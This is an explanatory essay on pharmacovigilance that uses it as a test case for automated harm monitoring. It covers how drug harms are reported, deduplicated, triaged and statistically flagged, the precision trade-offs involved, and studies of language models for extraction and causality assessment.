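# Automated pharmacovigilance as a test case for AI systems that monitor for harm

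## How medicines are monitored for harm after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing harms from medicines, and most of it happens after regulators have approved a medicine for sale. It relies on case reports, each of which describes one patient who took a medicine and then suffered something that a doctor, a pharmacist or the patient thought the medicine might have caused. Health authorities receive millions of these reports every year, far more than their staff could read closely, and since the late 1990s they have used software to pick out the combinations of drug and illness that are reported unexpectedly often. Human reviewers then decide which combinations to investigate. Health authorities therefore have more than 25 years' experience of automated monitoring for harm, which makes drug safety a useful test case for using AI systems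 to monitor other AI systems or human organisations.

Pharmacovigilance distinguishes adverse events from adverse drug reactions. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after a patient takes a medicine, whatever the cause. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that someone suspects or knows the medicine caused. If an 80-year-old on sleeping pills falls and breaks a hip, that is an adverse event, but it is hard to tell from one case whether the pills caused it. Much of the drug safety system exists because of this difficulty.

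### What trials before approval miss

Companies test new medicines in clinical trials, which are good at catching common harms that appear quickly. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, a review of trials in leading medical journals, notes that trials tend to miss rare reactions, reactions that take a long time to appear, and drug interactions.

Too few people take a medicine before approval to reveal rare reactions reliably. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance of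 seeing at least one case among 1,787 patients is about 16%, and a single case would prove little because liver failure has other causes too. Once a million people have taken the medicine, about 100 will have had the reaction.

Detecting delayed harms takes long follow-up as well as many patients. Under an international guideline from 1994, at least 1,000 people should take a long-term medicine before approval, at least 100 of them for a year, among other things. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm both numbers for 73% of the ordinary medicines meant for chronic use but for only 7 of the 101 orphan ones. By their counts, 35 of the orphan medicines met the one-year requirement, and the public documents gave no one-year figure for another 24. Even full compliance would yield no information about a harm that takes five years to develop. Across all the medicines in the study, the median number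 of people exposed also fell, from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 from 2017 onwards.

Trial organisers tend to exclude the patients most likely to suffer drug interactions. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* reports that trials leave out people who take several medicines at once and seldom enrol pregnant women, children or the elderly, although doctors later prescribe the drugs to all of these groups. According to the paper, about 10% of marketed drugs in both Europe and the United States later turn out to have serious adverse reactions.

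### Thalidomide and the programme of 1968

The thalidomide disaster, which shaped the modern system, struck one of those groups, pregnant women. Companies began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it became popular for morning sickness. Animal tests had suggested that it was safe, but according to *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy*, nobody had screened it in humans before the authorities licensed it. In 1961 an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* about a pattern of malformations in newborn babies. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that malformations normally affected about 1.5% of births, but up to 20% where the mother had taken thalidomide. In Germany, a Dr Lenz also voiced suspicion of the drug. It left the market in late November 1961. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it had caused severe birth defects in more than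 10,000 children.

McBride could give a percentage because he could compare the number of damaged babies with all births among women who had taken the drug. The system that governments built afterwards lacks this denominator because it relies on spontaneous reporting, in which clinicians, patients and companies send in the cases they notice and nobody counts everyone who took the medicine without trouble. *Networks*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), recounts that the World Health Assembly called in 1963 for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions". WHO started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 with 10 countries, and more than 170 countries and territories now belong to it.

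### The databases

Members of the programme send their case reports to VigiBase, the largest collection of its kind, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for WHO. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) operates EudraVigilance for the European Union. The database held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). There are more reports than cases because one patient's case often generates an initial report and several follow-ups. Almost 1.8 million reports on approved medicines arrived in 2025.

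In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept drug reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until 11 March 2026, when it moved them into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, exported the totals on launch day and found 32.8 million FAERS reports, about 2.1 million of them received in 2025. Ten weeks earlier, Panajotovikj and Mestres had counted 26.3 million in FAERS, or 20.3 million after removing duplicates. Lakhan counted reports rather than cases, so follow-ups probably explain part of the gap. Adding the VigiBase and FAERS totals together would double-count about 11.1 million reports that are in both databases.

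The FDA designed AEMS to replace seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to pet food, and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, says that releasing raw data before FDA staff have vetted it is dangerous because people will draw wrong conclusions. His worry is fair, since the FDA itself warns users of the public dashboard that nobody has confirmed the information in the reports, that a report does not establish cause, and that the data cannot be used to determine how often a reaction occurs.

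### From one report to a changed label

In 2025, European regulators assessed a possible link between the antipsychotic clozapine and appendicitis. The example below follows that case using an invented patient, but the procedure and the outcome are real.

A surgeon who removes the appendix of a man taking clozapine may wonder whether the drug contributed to his appendicitis. She can report the case to her national authority or to the manufacturer, but reporting by clinicians and patients is largely voluntary, and many never do it. If she writes to the manufacturer, its staff log the report, judge its urgency, enter and check the data, and add a medical assessment. They also translate her wording into a standard term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators share, so that "burst appendix" and "acute appendicitis" can be grouped in related categories. The company has 15 days to send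 a serious case to EudraVigilance, or 90 days for a non-serious one.

Most reports reach regulators through companies. In 2025, companies submitted 1.53 million, or 86%, of the reports on approved medicines in EudraVigilance, according to EMA. Regulators therefore depend heavily on firms to report suspected harms from their own products, and firms do not always do so. PharmTech (2026) described an FDA warning to Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, over three unreported deaths, one of them a suicide.

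Once the surgeon's report is in the database, an algorithm checks it for duplicates, since the hospital and the manufacturer may both have reported the same patient's case. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025. The report is then counted with the others. For each active substance, software produces a periodic summary of the reactions in the database and marks those that stand out statistically. EMA and the national authorities received 14,555 of these summaries in 2025, covering 2,799 substances. If appendicitis appears with clozapine more often than expected from the rest of the database, the pair becomes a statistical alert.

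An alert becomes a signal only when someone judges that it suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and an event, and that the link merits investigation. Regulators call this judgement validation, and it removes most candidates. In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 drug-event pairs in detail. About two thirds came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from medical journals. The reviewers closed 894, kept 99 under watch, had 175 still open at year end, and sent 33 (2.7%) to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the expert body that assesses signals for the whole EU.

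National authorities contributed another 27, so the committee considered 60 signals. Evaluation at this stage means reading the case reports as a series, going back to the trial data, searching the literature and sometimes commissioning studies of patient records. For 26 signals, including clozapine and appendicitis, the committee recommended a change to the product information, the text that tells doctors and patients about known risks. Another 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. The remaining signal, concerning elderly people who needed hospital care after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review.

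The American procedure is similar but more public at an early stage. Each quarter, the FDA publishes *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a list of drugs under evaluation, with a prominent reminder that an entry does not mean the drug has the risk. The agency may then take no action, require a new label or other safeguards, or suspend or withdraw the product.

### Which steps are automated

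Software already does a good deal of this work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes drug-safety guidance, gives examples of programs in routine use. They code the names of medicines in VigiBase, find duplicates in VigiBase and FAERS, sort incoming case reports at the Swedish regulator and at drug companies, and search the literature for EudraVigilance. Regulators and companies also use automated triage to decide which statistical alerts people should see. People still validate the alerts, assess cause and decide whether to change a label, though there have been attempts to support validation with machine learning. At the end of 2025, CIOMS still described the use of large language models as early exploration and much of the field's AI research as experimental.

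CIOMS defines AI broadly and dates its first real-world use in pharmacovigilance to the late 1990s, when authorities began running disproportionality analysis. This method compares how often an event is reported with one drug and with all other drugs in the same database. CIOMS calls this AI "simple, narrow, and rule-based". The ratio serves the same purpose as any newer classifier, which is to select a few items for human attention from a set too large to read, and the same measures of success and failure apply to both, though some readers will object to calling a ratio of counts AI.

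### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

Imagine a database with 100,000 drug-event pairs, of which 100 are true harms. The share of true harms among everything the monitor examines is the prevalence, here 0.1%. A detector goes through all the pairs. Its recall, the share of true harms that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of harmless pairs that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. Both figures sound respectable, and they produce these counts:

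| | True harms | Harmless pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true harms. Here it is 80 out of 5,075, or about 1.6%, so a reviewer will dismiss roughly 62 false alerts for every true one. Precision is this low, even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless pair in twenty, because there are 999 harmless pairs for every harmful one.

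Precision depends on prevalence at least as much as on the detector. The same detector's precision rises to 94% on a test set in which half the pairs are true harms. CIOMS notes that safety signals and duplicates are so rare that testers may have to enrich their test sets with positive examples to have enough to measure, and it urges special care over whether the results will hold in real use. A precision figure from an enriched set will not hold unless someone recalculates it for the prevalence in the live database.

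In real monitoring, nobody has a complete list of the true harms. EMA's 2.7%, for instance, is the share of reviewed pairs that went forward to the committee. It is not the precision of the statistical screen, because people had already done some of the selecting and the review also included journal articles. The invented numbers show failures that a working system can hide. The 20 harms that the detector did not flag are missed signals, and patients go on taking those drugs without a warning. The 4,995 false alerts can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency of people who see many unhelpful alerts to dismiss the correct ones as well.

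The absence of a flag does not prove that a drug is safe. Of the unflagged pairs, 99.98% are harmless, but 99.9% of all pairs were harmless before the detector ran. If a pair is unflagged, the chance that it is harmful falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. This reduction is useful, but a fifth of all the harmful pairs remain unflagged.

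## How software reads, codes and sorts case reports

A person or a program must convert a surgeon's letter about a burst appendix into standard codes before a database can count it. Software now does part of this work in five steps. The last column of the table draws mainly on CIOMS's list of AI systems in routine use.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Use by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
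| Extraction | Letters, call notes, scanned forms | Drug, event, patient and reporter in separate fields | Routine for some simple fields; language models in pilots |
| Coding | "Burst appendix", a brand name | A MedDRA term, a standard drug code | Routine for medicine names in VigiBase |
| Duplicate detection | Pairs of reports | A verdict on whether both describe one case | Routine in VigiBase and FAERS |
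| Triage | A single report | A priority for human reading | Routine at the Swedish regulator and some companies |
| Causality assessment | A report, the drug's label, medical literature | A category such as "possible" or "probable" | Mostly studies; people decide |

### Extraction and translation

A company must submit a report once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and an adverse reaction. *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (2022), by the FDA officials Robert Ball and Gerald Dal Pan, reviews how well software can find such details. It compares systems by F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which equals 1 for a perfect system. In one industry project, the scores ranged from 0.91 for the reporter's occupation down to 0.36 for the sentences that described the adverse event, the most important item. If software misses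 a reaction at this stage, the case may never reach the database, and no later step can recover it. Reactions that the software detects but nobody reported add noise to the counts.

Large language models seem to have improved matters. CIOMS describes a pilot in which a drug company gave GPT-4, now an old model, a template of fields to fill and hints about where to look for each one. Four experienced employees then processed a set of cases, either by hand or starting from the fields the model had filled. An average case contained 69.4 data points, of which 2.4 (about 3.5%) needed correcting. The company estimated that using the model saved 39% of the time, about 20 minutes a case.

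Some fields scored below that average. Agreement with the correct entries ranged across fields from 85% to 100% for reports from clinical studies, but from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes. The company had a person check every case, but the count of corrections depends on staff noticing the mistakes, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

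Many reports also need translating. In another CIOMS example, a translation assistant cut the effort of translating Portuguese reports by about 30%, and human translators still checked all its work. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a model on case reports from the drug company GSK and had experts examine its English translations of 210 Japanese reports. About 59% of the translations had at least one error in a drug name, and 66% had at least one in an adverse event. The model was small and is now dated, so these rates are a poor guide to how current translators perform, but the guardrails the team built around it are of more lasting interest.

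One guardrail looks for invented or omitted terms. It searches the Japanese original and the English translation for every drug name in GSK's dictionary and every event term in MedDRA, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. If a term appears in only one of the texts, the model may have invented or omitted it, so the guardrail diverts the report for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the model had made up.

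Twenty cases are too few to show that such errors cannot get through. Even if each case had contained one invented name, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The guardrail also missed some misspelled drug names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation. It was too strict with event terms, many of which failed to match even in human translations, possibly because people describe reactions in many everyday ways. Because it only compares lists of terms, it would pass a translation that named the right drug and reaction but wrongly said that the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug.

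Hakim and colleagues also tried two softer guardrails. One measures how much a document differs from known case reports, to keep out irrelevant text. Given one real report and one unrelated document, it would rank the unrelated one as more different about 80% of the time. The other highlights words the model was uncertain about, so that reviewers know where to look. However, the clinically accurate translations tended to show more uncertainty than the inaccurate ones, so a reviewer who read only the most uncertain translations would tend to read the better ones. The team suggests that the model may have been overconfident on the cases it got wrong.

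### Coding

Software that codes reactions has to choose among about 28,000 MedDRA terms at the level most analyses use, and several may fit the same phrase. CIOMS warns testers not to automatically count a neighbouring term as an error, so the measured accuracy of coding depends a good deal on how strict the tester was. CIOMS considers coding one of the simpler tasks, which may need little human intervention.

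Small inconsistencies in coding still matter when software counts reports. If half the reports of burst appendices are coded under one term and half under another, a statistical alert based on a single term may not appear. Choosing the wrong drug code is worse, because it removes a report from one medicine's count and adds it to another's.

*Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of language models in drug safety. Extracting terms from free text was the most common task, and several studies also linked the terms to MedDRA. Few teams had tested their models on data from other sources, so a model that codes tweets or one company's reports well may do worse on another organisation's reports.

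### Finding duplicates

Duplicate reports of one patient's case can make the link between a drug and an event look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on which reports are duplicated. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to prevent duplicates, such as giving each case a worldwide identifier that stays the same when organisations pass the report on. At present, identifiers solve only a small part of the problem, as they linked only about 65,000 pairs in a VigiBase snapshot of about 36 million reports.

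The alternative is to compare the contents of the reports. To remove duplicates from FAERS, Panajotovikj and Mestres treated two reports as duplicates if all the compared fields matched, or if the reports differed only by one missing element or a single character. Fixed rules like these are easy to run, but they will miss duplicates that differ more than the rules allow.

Any method of detecting duplicates has to cope with how rarely two reports match. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports in which 10% have a single duplicate. The database contains about 500 billion possible pairs, of which 50,000 are duplicates, so a random pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a duplicate. A program that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false matches, ten for every real duplicate pair.

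For more than a decade, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports in VigiBase. It uses probabilistic record matching, which compares two reports field by field and calculates how much more likely they would be to agree if they described the same case than if they were unrelated. Two reports of the same case should mention the same drug. If only one report in 10,000 mentions that drug, an unrelated report would match by chance once in 10,000 times, so a match multiplies the odds of a duplicate by about 10,000. If one report in 20 mentions paracetamol, a match on paracetamol multiplies the odds by only 20.

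If the two reports also agree on the date of onset (one in 3,650, over ten years), the patient's age (one in 80) and sex (one in two), the factors for the rare drug multiply to about 5.8 billion. With starting odds of 1 to 10 million, a duplicate is then about 580 times likelier than a coincidence. With paracetamol, the product is about 12 million, so a duplicate is only about as likely as a coincidence. These numbers are invented and ignore recording errors, but the real program works on the same principle. It adds up the logarithms of such ratios, subtracts points for mismatches, gives no points for missing fields and flags a pair whose total passes a threshold. It subtracts fewer points for mismatched event terms than for mismatched drugs because coding is more ambiguous for events.

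Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that the matches are independent. They are not independent in a vaccination campaign, because many people of similar age receive the same product in the same week. The older vigiMatch corrected for some of these correlations, but it used worldwide frequencies, so a match on a drug that was rare worldwide but common in one country looked like strong evidence of duplication there.

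The centre's own researchers ran the older program on all the reports from two African countries (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*). Removing the suspected duplicates would have eliminated 5,679 of 19,042 reports (30%) from one country and 860 of 4,363 from the other. A doctor examined 15 of the flagged pairs from each country and found no true duplicates. The samples were small, but the result suggests that the program would have discarded mostly genuine reports from countries that had sent few to begin with.

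The new version uses each country's own frequencies and also reads dates in the free text. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence, separately for drugs and vaccines. To measure precision at the true prevalence of duplicates, the researchers fed random pairs of reports to each program until it had flagged 100. The new program went through 20.5 billion pairs of drug reports to reach that number. The doctor confirmed 54 of its 100 flagged pairs, against 41 for the old program. For vaccines, where the centre had stopped using the old program because of its false matches, 92 of the new program's 100 were confirmed. In sets of known duplicates, the new program found 40% to 86% of those for drugs, up from 24% to 53%, and 80% to 85% of those for vaccines.

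A pair of drug reports that the program flags is roughly 100 million times more likely to be a duplicate than a random pair. But with a precision of 54%, deleting one report from every flagged pair would often delete a real case. Some of the duplicates that the program misses are impossible to identify, because national authorities remove identifying details before they send reports to VigiBase.

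CIOMS describes another program for finding duplicates, used by a regulator it does not name, although the scale and details fit the FDA. The program compares both coded fields and free text, groups matching reports and picks the most representative report in each group. An early version found 77% of known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports, with 95% precision, but only 13% in a set of reports on other biological medicines, with 100% precision. Later versions had F1 scores above 0.9 in some tests with drug reports. By 30 July 2025 the program had screened more than 30 million reports and was handling about 8,000 new ones a day.

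### Triage

Triage decides which reports people read first, or at all. It depends largely on whether a case is serious, meaning that the patient died, was in danger of dying, went to hospital, or suffered a disability or a birth defect. Ball and Dal Pan cite a classifier of seriousness with an F1 score between 0.76 and 0.79. F1 combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show how many serious cases the classifier missed. A program with 95% recall and 66% precision has an F1 of 0.78 and misses one serious case in 20. A program with 66% recall and 95% precision has the same F1 but misses about one in three. In the EU, a company that mistook a serious case for a non-serious one could take 90 days to report it instead of 15.

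The FDA has also tried to sort reports by how informative they are. Its best programs scored above 0.80 at recognising reports with enough detail for a reviewer to judge cause, but programs for other parts of the causality assessment did worse. Ball and Dal Pan concluded that setting aside uninformative reports might be a sensible place to start. However, a report with little detail may be the first sign of a new harm, so moving it down the queue does less damage than removing it.

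### Judging whether the drug was to blame

Causality assessment means judging whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction. For some reports, this judgment determines whether the company must send the case to a regulator urgently. Laboratory tests can't settle most cases, so researchers score software by its agreement with experts, who often disagree with each other.

The best-tested system in the CIOMS report is a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked factors, such as the timing of the reaction and whether the drug's label already lists it. Its designers took the structure from a decision tree they had developed with drug safety physicians. They trained the model on 50,000 of a company's cases and tested it on 20,000 others. It found 90% of the drug-event pairs that experts had judged causal, and the experts agreed with 77.8% of the pairs it classed as causal.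 One of its inputs was the original reporter's opinion about the cause, so part of its success may come from repeating a human judgement. All the cases were solicited, meaning the company had collected them through organised programmes, so the results may not hold for spontaneous reports.

Language models have had more trouble. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with a panel of three pharmacy students and a doctor on 723 FAERS cases. Both used the Naranjo scale, a ten-item questionnaire whose total score rates the drug's role in the reaction as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. The model and the panel chose the same category in 45.0% of cases, and their total scores barely correlated (r = 0.08).

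The panel and the model often disagreed on the item covering whether the reaction came after the patient took the drug. The panel gave no points in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates, while the model often gave two points because it inferred the order of events from context. They agreed perfectly on three other items, but only because FAERS reports never contained the information, so both gave zero. An earlier study by Heckmann and others, which used smaller biomedical models and 150 reports, reached 63.3% agreement on the category. GPT-5.2 did better on the individual items, but a few points on one item can move a case into another category.

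Heckmann and colleagues then adjusted the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and report that agreement rose to 72.0%. This gain should carry little weight because it depended on the panel's answers, which nobody would have in advance in live use. No single temperature worked better across cases, so they chose one for each case using a score that included agreement with the panel.

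*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided the task of judging whether a drug caused a reaction among four language-model agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one decides whether a doctor could observe or measure the reaction, and one weighs the clinical evidence. On 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports, the final categories matched the experts' in 79.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.587, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the item about alternative causes, agreement was 85.4% but kappa was only 0.269, because chance would have produced about 80% agreement.

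A junior assessor read the reasoning of MARCA's agents and filled in the questionnaire, so the 79.4% describes a person working with software. A junior assessor had also drafted the expert answers, which a senior colleague reviewed. The team also tested the effect of showing the system similar cases that experts had already scored. Agreement on objective evidence rose from 18.3% to 100%, but only among 60 pairs that the researchers had picked because the first attempt disagreed with the experts on at least one item. Because of this selection, the test provides little evidence of how often the extra material would spoil a correct answer.

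Irrelevant details may sway a model as well. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (October 2025), Liu, Zhang and Bala took 1,000 FAERS records of cancer patients and asked two models whether the reported event would happen. They added one social detail at a time, such as education, housing, insurance or religion, and left the medical facts unchanged. Answering as a general practitioner, GPT-4o predicted the event for 76.3% of patients described as homeless and 51.8% of those described as homeowners. A biomedical version of Llama, answering as a patient, predicted it for 73.8% of those described as not having finished high school and 43.4% of those described as having a postgraduate degree.

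The wording of the test probably exaggerated the effect. The prompt told the models that the answer without the social detail was "Yes", then told them to reconsider in light of that detail. Some of the details may also be medically relevant, since homelessness could plausibly affect the risk of an overdose. Even so, some of the models' explanations were absurd, such as that retirement reduces abdominal discomfort because retired people have less stress at work. The experiment shows that a prompt can lead a model to use such details, but not how often this would happen if an ordinary report mentioned a patient's housing in passing.

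### How much people still need to check

The first reason to automate is the volume of reports. FAERS received 781,619 in 2011 and more than two million in 2025. If each report took as long to enter by hand as the cases in the GPT-4 pilot, about 51 minutes, entering two million would take roughly 1,000 people working full time for a year. Software also applies its rules consistently. Barrett and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which human assessors, overwhelmed by false matches, misclassified true duplicates that vigiMatch later found.

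Ball and Dal Pan accepted much of this in 2022. They wanted experts to spend their time on difficult judgements instead of copying details out of narratives. But they argued that a person still needed to take part in every decision (a "human in the loop"), and that the combination should perform at least as well as people alone. They thought full automation would need an F1 score close to 1 where a mistake could hide an important signal. As a further test, they proposed that experts should find no obvious pattern in the software's errors, and that the errors should resemble disagreements among experts.

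GPT-5.2 failed that test when it guessed at missing dates. The older vigiMatch, which had been in routine use for years, also failed it because its false matches were concentrated in particular countries. An overall precision figure would not have revealed this problem without a breakdown by country.

Since 2022, extraction has improved enough that people in some pilots mainly correct forms instead of filling them in. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that narrow tasks with checkable answers are closer to practical use than independent reasoning about drug safety. Causality assessment still depends on that kind of reasoning, and the newer studies give little reason to think it is any closer to practical use.

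The larger change is in how the FDA handles duplicates. In 2022 it was still building its duplicate finder into its systems. The program described by CIOMS now processes every incoming report, which is too many for people to confirm its output. Reviewers see that output only when they examine a particular series of cases, and they can then overrule the program's choice of which report represents a set of duplicates. This is closer to a human on the loop, who supervises a system that makes the decisions. CIOMS notes that the FDA intended to audit the program periodically but had no solid quality assurance plan for its routine use. No one had yet investigated how removing the suspected duplicates would change the statistical alerts.

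## How reporting statistics raise an alert

After software has coded the reports and removed suspected duplicates, it counts them. For any one drug and one event, every report in the database belongs in one of four cells. In an invented database of 400,000 reports, a drug called A might produce this table:

| | Reports with the event | Reports without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 20 | b = 1,980 | 2,000 |
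| All other drugs | c = 400 | d = 397,600 | 398,000 |
| Total | 420 | 399,580 | 400,000 |

The event appears in 1% of the reports on drug A and in about 0.1% of the reports on all other drugs. Disproportionality analysis expresses that difference as a single number, and software repeats the calculation for every drug-event pair in the database.

### Why the table cannot give a rate of harm

Like all spontaneous reporting data, these data do not include a count of the people who took drug A. Suppose the 20 reports cover every case. If 20,000 people took the drug, one in 1,000 suffered the event, and if 20 million took it, one in a million did. The four cells are identical either way, so no formula that uses only those cells can calculate the incidence, the share of exposed people who suffer the event.

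The 1% and 0.1% figures are both shares of reports, so they don't mean that drug A makes the event ten times as likely. If drug A also caused a mild rash that brought in another 2,000 reports, the event's share of its reports would fall to 0.5% and the ratio would halve, even though the drug would still be causing the event in the same number of people.

An analyst could divide the reports by sales or prescriptions instead. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers developed disproportionality analysis partly to avoid this, since taking counts and denominators from different sources introduces distortions. Comparing reports with other reports removes some distortions, but not those that affect one particular pair of drug and event. If doctors report reactions to drug A at half the rate they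 do for other drugs, whatever the reaction, a and b both halve and the ratio stays the same.

The method assumes that the reports on other drugs show how often the event occurs among people taking medicines in general. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), this is reasonable if those reports cover a wide range of products, most of them unconnected with the event. The guideline also cites evidence that reporting ratios correlate with relative risks from epidemiological studies, which do have denominators. This correlation justifies using the ratios to choose what to investigate, but a ratio of 10 cannot be read as a tenfold risk, and Fusaroli and colleagues reject that reading even for carefully adjusted ratios.

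### PRR, ROR and IC

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 2,000) / (400 / 398,000) ≈ 9.95

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20 / 1,980) / (400 / 397,600) ≈ 10.0

The two ratios are close here because the event is rare in both rows. Either can be given with a 95% confidence interval to allow for chance. For the ROR, the standard error of the natural logarithm is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, and the interval runs from about 6.4 to 15.8. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, which contains 20 reports.

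The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that the database would contain if the drug and the event were unrelated. Drug A has 2,000 of the 400,000 reports, so it should have the same proportion of the 420 reports of the event: 2,000 × 420 / 400,000 = 2.1. With O for the observed count and E for the expected count,

IC = log2 [(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log2 (20.5 / 2.6) ≈ 2.98

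An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling. Drug A's score therefore corresponds to a little under eight times the expected number. The raw ratio, 20 / 2.1, is higher, at about 9.5, because it leaves out the 0.5 added to both the observed and expected counts.

### Shrinking small counts

Raw ratios are unstable for rare combinations of drug and event. If the expected number of reports for a pair is 0.02, a single report is 50 times that number, and one coding mistake could produce it. Large databases contain very many such pairs. To protect against this, Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, proposed shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little data behind it.

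With the halves added, the single report gives 1.5 / 0.52, or about 2.9 instead of 50. A pair with 100 reports against 2 expected has the same raw ratio but only shrinks to about 40. The reason is easier to see when the formula is rewritten as a weighted average of 1 and the raw ratio:

(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × (O / E), where w = 0.5 / (E + 0.5)

When the expected count is 0.02, the weight on 1 is 96%. When the expected count is 2, the weight is 20%.

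The same formula has a Bayesian derivation. Let λ be the pair's true reporting ratio. Before looking at the pair's data, the analyst assumes that λ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with parameters α and β. The observed count O is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with mean λE. Combining the two gives an updated estimate of λ, (α + O) / (β + E). Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives the ratio inside the IC.

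The FDA's method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, estimates the starting curve from the database instead of fixing it in advance. The curve is a mixture of two gamma distributions, so that one can fit the many unremarkable pairs and the other the few with high ratios. The method chooses the parameters that best fit the counts of all the pairs together, so the data determine how strongly it pulls each ratio down. A pair's score is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), the exponential of the average value of ln λ after updating. Its lower bound, EB05, is the value that λ has a 95% chance of exceeding.

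Some studies that report an EBGM seem not to have applied any shrinkage. *Safety assessment of laronidase* and *Data mining and safety analysis of dual orexin receptor antagonists (DORAs)*, two studies of FAERS data, both give a formula for EBGM that simplifies to O / E. Under that formula, the single report above would score 50 and could raise an alert on its own, which the FDA's method is designed to prevent.

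### Thresholds and who uses them

According to *Hypersensitivity reactions to anticancer agents*, the main organisations had adopted different measures by 2011. Published studies now often calculate all four. For example, *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations* counted a drug only if it met every threshold below and some extra conditions.

| Measure | Common alert rule | Users | Drug A |
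|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, at least 3 reports | UK regulator (as of 2011) | PRR 9.95, chi-squared about 150 |
| ROR | Lower 95% bound above 1, at least 3 reports | Netherlands; EMA, with extra conditions | Lower bound 6.4 |
| IC | Lower 95% bound above 0 | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for WHO | Lower bound 2.3 |
| EBGM | EB05 above 2 | FDA (as of 2011) | Depends on the rest of the database |

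Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes EMA's extra conditions. EMA calculates the ROR separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. A pair becomes a statistical alert if, in at least one region, the lower bound exceeds 1 and there are at least five reports, or three for medicines under additional monitoring. The event must also be on a list of important medical events.

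The rules give different results mostly when counts are small. Suppose a database holds three reports of a pair, against 0.5 expected. The ROR is about 6 and its lower bound about 1.9, so a rule with a minimum of three reports raises an alert. The lower bound of the IC is about −0.2, so the Uppsala rule does not. Using the IC delays discovery until more reports arrive if the reaction is real, but saves a reviewer some time if the reports are a coincidence. EMA's minimum of five reports also prevents an alert here, though more crudely.

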